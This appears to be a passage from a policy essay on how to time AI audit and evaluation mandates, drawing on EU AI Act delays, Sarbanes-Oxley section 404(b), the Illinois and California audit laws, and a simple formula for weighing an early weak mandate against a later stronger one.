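The European Union has tried two of these approaches with its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and a year later for systems that are parts of products such as medical devices and lifts.

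Only some of these systems need an outside assessment. Companies can assess most stand-alone systems themselves. Systems in products follow the rules for the product, which often involve a notified body. Makers of systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features can do their own assessment if they follow official standards, but must use a notified body if no standards exist.

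In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Companies could in principle have complied without them, because following a standard is optional and mainly creates a presumption that the company has met the law. But each would have had to work out for itself what the law's general wording required. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that approve notified bodies, and the two delays made each other worse because late standards would have sent more biometric systems to those bodies.

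In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start conditional. It would first decide that standards and other help were available. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for systems in products, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. For stand-alone systems, the start would have been the earlier of

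Commission's decision + 6 months, or 2 December 2027.

In their provisional deal, the Parliament and the national governments rejected the condition and kept the latest dates as fixed dates, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this law and gives the late standards and late national authorities as reasons. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun, so a company that relied on the original date had to keep preparing until almost the last week.

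Fixing the dates gave companies certainty and meant that the Commission, which would have been judging whether its own work was on time, no longer controlled the start. It also ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, declaring the standards ready on 1 December 2026 would have started the stand-alone duties on 1 June 2027, six months before the date in the final law. The new dates also do not ensure that the standards will be ready. The regulation's preamble says that the Commission should have the supporting material in place in due time, but sets no consequence if it does not. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, reports that work on the standards is continuing.

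Postponing the stand-alone duties by sixteen months gives companies more time to release designs that may never have to meet them. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the regulation makes clear that one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A company that lawfully sells a single unit on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling that design to private customers without meeting the new requirements. A legislature that postpones a duty can avoid this by keeping the original cut-off date for existing systems.

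The regulation is also meant to relieve the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess certain products may, under some conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate approval under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. The bodies can gain experience during it, but they will still need full approval before the busiest period. Such approvals can take so long that the EU had too few approved bodies when its medical device rules began to apply.

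### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

The EU kept to its schedule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code of practice that many developers have signed includes outside evaluation of the riskiest models and a way to proceed if no evaluator is available.

A developer that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that looked early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, but failed to appoint a qualified one. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable,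 and explain to the Commission's AI Office how it met the conditions for the exception.

This is a sensible way to start a duty before the market is ready. A shortage of evaluators does not block releases, as it could under a strict rule, and the duty begins to apply automatically as evaluators become available. But the developer largely controls whether the search succeeds, because it writes the call, sets the terms and decides who is qualified. If it offers four days of access and insists on approving the report, good evaluators may well decline, and the developer can then truthfully report that it found nobody.

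A mandate could keep the exception and remove most of this control. The regulator could maintain a list of qualified evaluators and set the minimum access a call for evaluators must offer. It could also require developers to report every applicant they turned down and why. If the search still failed, the regulator could appoint an evaluator or send its own staff, and the exception would cover only the time this took. The exception should also end on a set date, so that companies do not come to treat it as the norm.

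### Section 404(b) and the small companies that never started

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows what can happen to companies in the later stages of a mandate. Passed after Enron collapsed, it required the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) also required an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes what followed.

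Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply from 2004, the same year the new oversight board for auditors adopted its standard for the work. The SEC had estimated that the managers' part would cost about $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor. A March 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, found an average total first-year cost of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million for the auditor's attestation. Those companies were much larger than a typical listed company, with average revenue of $5 billion, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

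The cost of joining the regime fell over time. GAO cites a study finding that, between 2004 and 2007, audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company became subject to the rule, compared with about 8% for companies already subject to it. In GAO's own sample from 2019 to 2023, the median rise for newly subject companies was 13%, or $219,000. The samples differ, and neither isolates the cost of the attestation, but auditors and companies had evidently learned from experience. Part of the early cost also came from starting with an untested standard, which the oversight board replaced in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

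Smaller companies were supposed to follow in 2005, but the SEC repeatedly postponed their start. In October 2009, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it announced what it called the last postponement, to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010. In July 2010, before any of these companies had to file an attestation, Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption covered nearly 6,000 companies, which made up only about 6% of the value of American shares. In 2012, Congress added an exemption of up to five years for many newly listed companies.

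The exemption may have been the right decision. A small biotechnology company told GAO that losing it would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The evidence on what investors lost is mixed. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of the small exempt companies had to correct a material error in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies under the rule. The rate was 4% for the newly listed companies, but they might have made more errors anyway because they are younger. Attestation also misses many problems. In one study that GAO reviewed, auditors had warned about internal controls at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts.

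But in 2002 Congress had decided the opposite, and the postponements gave opponents eight years to reverse it. The larger companies had already paid to set up their controls, so they had less to gain from fighting the rule. After each postponement, the smaller companies still faced the whole cost and had a strong reason to keep lobbying. A legislature that uses stages should therefore put every company it most wants to cover in the first one, because a second stage may never begin. In AI, that includes any small developer with a very dangerous model.

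### Illinois and California

Illinois chose a fixed date and a narrow kind of evaluation, while California began with rules for evaluators and has not yet required anyone to hire one. The two states' timetables are similar.

| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Act takes effect; large developers register and may have to pay fees | |
| 1 May 2027 | | State publishes criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) |
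| 1 December 2027 | | Register of AI auditors opens |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks and yearly audits become compulsory | Original deadline for the IVO criteria |
| 1 January 2029 | | Unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits |

In Illinois, a developer that later grows past the revenue threshold has 90 days to retain an auditor, according to Levi and colleagues. That is enough time to sign a contract but little time to prepare records. Because the audits are yearly, the public might not see a report until late 2028 or early 2029.

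The act makes frameworks and audits compulsory on the same day. An auditor needs a record of how a company has followed its framework, and most of the large developers covered by the act will have one by 2028 because California's SB 53 already requires them to publish and follow a framework. Without that record, starting both requirements at once would be a serious fault.

It is less clear who is eligible to carry out the audits. Levi and colleagues report that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Accountants have such standards, but there are no agreed equivalents for frontier AI. Yet a developer that fails to get an audit faces the act's penalties. Illinois officials could use 2027 to publish guidance on who qualifies and to observe a few trial audits. Levi and colleagues already suggest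 that developers consider trial audits.

Illinois may also be able to benefit from California's review of auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the original deadline for California's IVO criteria was the day the Illinois audits begin. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the law, Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline eight months earlier in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). If the state meets the new date, Illinois developers will be able to look for auditors who have been through an official review there. The order also roughly halves the time California's officials have for the work, which includes consulting working groups. Consultation is probably the easiest part to cut short, but it is how officials would learn whether the criteria make sense to the people who must use them.

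The executive order is also a weaker commitment than a statute, because the next governor can withdraw it after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The dates in the laws would remain, so the worst likely outcome is a return to the slower timetable.

California's SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote, even though it gave companies almost five years' notice. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the removal among several changes made to answer opponents. A distant start date makes a requirement easier to propose but may do little to help it pass, since companies can object to a cost that is years away.

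The idea returned within about a year. The order asked for advice on placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers, and the state published its recommendations in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, including state safety standards and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to developers itself. These steps need new legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December 2026.

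California has therefore arrived at a reasonable order, partly by accident. Developers began publishing their frameworks in 2026, evaluators are due to get criteria and a register in 2027, and an audit requirement could follow. According to Mondaq's summary of SB 813, the state must also let auditors reuse earlier work that met substantially similar requirements, so a developer that pays for a good audit now may not have to pay for the same work again.

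A federal law could upset both timetables. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the discussion draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from passing new laws on how companies develop AI models, and would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If state duties ended when the President signed such a law and federal audits began two years later, no developer would have to be audited in between. Congress can prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

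### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A rough calculation can help a legislature decide between launching a weak mandate now and a better one later. Let *H* be the number of years that matter to the decision and *T* the length of the possible delay in years. A mandate's effectiveness is the share of preventable harm it prevents, from 0 to 1. The early mandate has effectiveness *e*₀ during the first *T* years and *e*₂ afterwards. The delayed mandate prevents nothing for *T* years and then has effectiveness *e*₁.

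Over the whole period, launching now is worth *e*₀*T* + *e*₂(*H* − *T*), while waiting is worth *e*₁(*H* − *T*). The legislature should therefore launch now if

*e*₀ × *T* > (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × (*H* − *T*).

The left side is the harm an early mandate prevents during the years when the country would otherwise have no mandate. The right side is what the country loses later if the early mandate never becomes as good as the one it could have had by waiting.

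Suppose *H* is 10 years and *T* is 2, the early mandate starts at 0.2, and waiting would produce 0.6. The left side is then 0.4 and the right side is 8 × (0.6 − *e*₂), so launching now is better only if *e*₂ exceeds 0.55, which means the early mandate has to become almost as good as the later one. If it stays at 0.2, it achieves 2.0 over the decade, against 4.8 for waiting. If it reaches 0.6, it achieves 5.2. The two-year head start adds only 0.4, so the decision depends mainly on whether the legislature can and will revise the early mandate.

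| Change to the example | Launching now wins if *e*₂ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Early mandate is twice as effective at first (*e*₀ = 0.4) | 0.50 |
| Early reports mislead people and do harm (*e*₀ = −0.1) | 0.63 |
| Delay of four years | 0.47 |
| Only the next five years matter | 0.47 |
| Each of the first two years is four times as dangerous as a later one | 0.40 |

Revision is uncertain. If the early mandate in the original example will either improve to 0.6 or stay at 0.2, launching now is the better choice only when the chance of improvement is above 87.5%, and few legislatures could honestly claim a chance that high.

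But waiting is uncertain too, as the small American companies and SB 53 show. If *q* is the chance that a postponed mandate ever starts, waiting is worth only 4.8*q*. Even an early mandate that never improves is better than waiting if *q* is below about 42%. If the early mandate has an even chance of improving, launching now is worth 3.6, which is better than waiting if *q* is below 75%. A legislature should therefore compare how likely it is to revise a weak law with how likely it is to pass a strong one later, though in many places neither is very likely.

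The rule has serious limits. Nobody can measure a mandate's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, so the inputs are guesses, and people will be tempted to choose guesses that support what they already wanted. The rule ignores costs. It also assumes that harm accumulates smoothly, but a single catastrophe in the first year could outweigh all later harm. Finally, it assumes that evaluation methods improve during the delay even if nobody is using them. If evaluators learn mainly by doing evaluations, a country that waits two years may end up with a mandate closer to the early one than to the better one it was waiting for.

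The rule is more useful when a legislature applies it to each duty separately. Auditors can already check documents and governance fairly reliably. If these audits would start at 0.5 and waiting would raise them only to 0.6, the threshold for *e*₂ is 0.475, so launching now is better even if the audits never improve. A binding verdict on a developer's total risk might start near 0.05 because the methods are immature, which would raise the threshold to almost 0.59. An early verdict could also give people false confidence.

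A frontier AI mandate could therefore begin by requiring developers to keep records and old model versions. Compliance and security audits could start a year later for the largest developers and anyone else with a very dangerous model. Capability tests could follow once the regulator had run trials and counted the available specialists. Evaluators could report on behaviour and total risk from the start of the audits, but those reports would not trigger automatic penalties until a review found that the methods could justify them.

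### Are preconditions an excuse for never acting?

Many supporters of regulation suspect that preconditions are an excuse for delay. No regime has perfect methods or enough staff, so an opponent can always name something else that is missing. The companies that complain about immature standards often have the most influence over how fast those standards mature. Public anger after an accident may also make a law possible, but that anger can fade during a long programme of preparation. On this view, it is better to impose an imperfect duty while the votes exist and fix it later.

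The charge is fair against some uses of preconditions. Anyone who says that a mandate must wait should be able to name who will meet the missing condition, by what date, and what evidence would convince them that it has been met. An opponent who can't is probably objecting to the mandate itself.

Ignoring preconditions also causes problems, as the US government showed in the summer of 2026 when it began to restrict the release of new models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. It predicts that officials without a standard will refuse every request to release a model. The author's employer was one of the companies affected, but the argument doesn't depend on that. An official who approves a model without a standard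 takes the blame if something goes wrong, and so has a strong incentive to refuse.

Deadlines are the usual remedy for endless preparation. The EU's experience shows that a legislature can move them, though only by voting in public. A deadline is harder to exploit if the law also specifies what happens when somebody misses it. For example, if the regulator has not published its criteria by 1 July, the law could require auditors to judge each developer against its own framework and a short list of requirements in the statute. Developers will help finish the criteria if they expect to prefer them to this fallback. The fallback must also be one that officials would carry out, or developers will ignore it.

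If there are too few private evaluators, a government institute can do the first evaluations as a fallback, or the regulator can appoint a team and bill the developer. The first option works only if the institute is ready. The American centre for testing AI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That would pay for four evaluations at the earlier estimate of $2.3 million each. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it. That would be a large improvement, but the money would also have to cover writing guidelines and standards, and Congress often provides less than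 it authorises.

A review clause requires the government to examine the mandate after a set time and propose changes. This addresses the main danger in the decision rule, that a weak early mandate stays weak. Accounting regulators revised their internal controls standard within three years of its first use. They did not need a new law because the details were not in the statute. The clause should require evaluators and developers to record hours, disputes and missed problems from the first day, because without data the reviewers will repeat the arguments from before the launch.

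Legislators also have to decide what happens if nobody acts on the review. Under a sunset clause, the mandate expires unless the legislature renews it, so opponents can end it by blocking a vote. If the mandate continues by default, supporters can keep it by blocking changes. A bad mandate can then survive for a long time, but developers who want it improved have a reason to take part in the review. For a mandate that is small at first by design, continuing by default seems the better choice.

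### A readiness checklist

The checklist describes the situation in early December 2026. The EU column covers high-risk systems because the code for general-purpose models binds only developers that have signed it.

| Question | Illinois | California | Federal bill | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear duty? | Yes, for developers above set thresholds | No duty to be audited | Yes, if Congress passes it | Yes, but only some systems need an outside assessor |
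| Can a developer tell what would fail? | Mostly | No state safety standards yet | For compliance, mostly; for adequacy, no | Not easily until the standards appear |
| Can current methods support the conclusion? | Yes, for documents and governance | Depends on the duty chosen | For compliance, yes; for adequacy, only as an opinion | Better for the products than for the AI in them |
| Are there enough evaluators? | Probably, but nobody has counted those eligible | Register due December 2027 | No licensed verifiers; a very small federal centre | Approvals are running late |
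| Are they independent? | Developer chooses and pays | Conflict rules exist; client chooses and pays | Officials could revoke a verifier's licence | Officials approve assessors; makers choose and pay |
| Will they get access? | To materials reasonably necessary | Only if the client agrees | To materials, staff and systems | To technical documents, and to data where needed |
| What follows a bad result? | Publication; fines of up to $3 million per violation | A court may consider the audit | Suspension in an emergency | The maker gets no certificate and cannot sell |
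| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 | No date for an audit duty | No date until the bill passes | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for products |
| What should happen next? | Settle who may audit; run trials in 2027 | Pass a duty with a date and a fallback | Fund and staff the licensing office before audits begin | Finish the standards and approve assessors in 2027 |
| Ready? | Nearly, for a compliance audit | No, but the groundwork is well ahead | No | Not yet |
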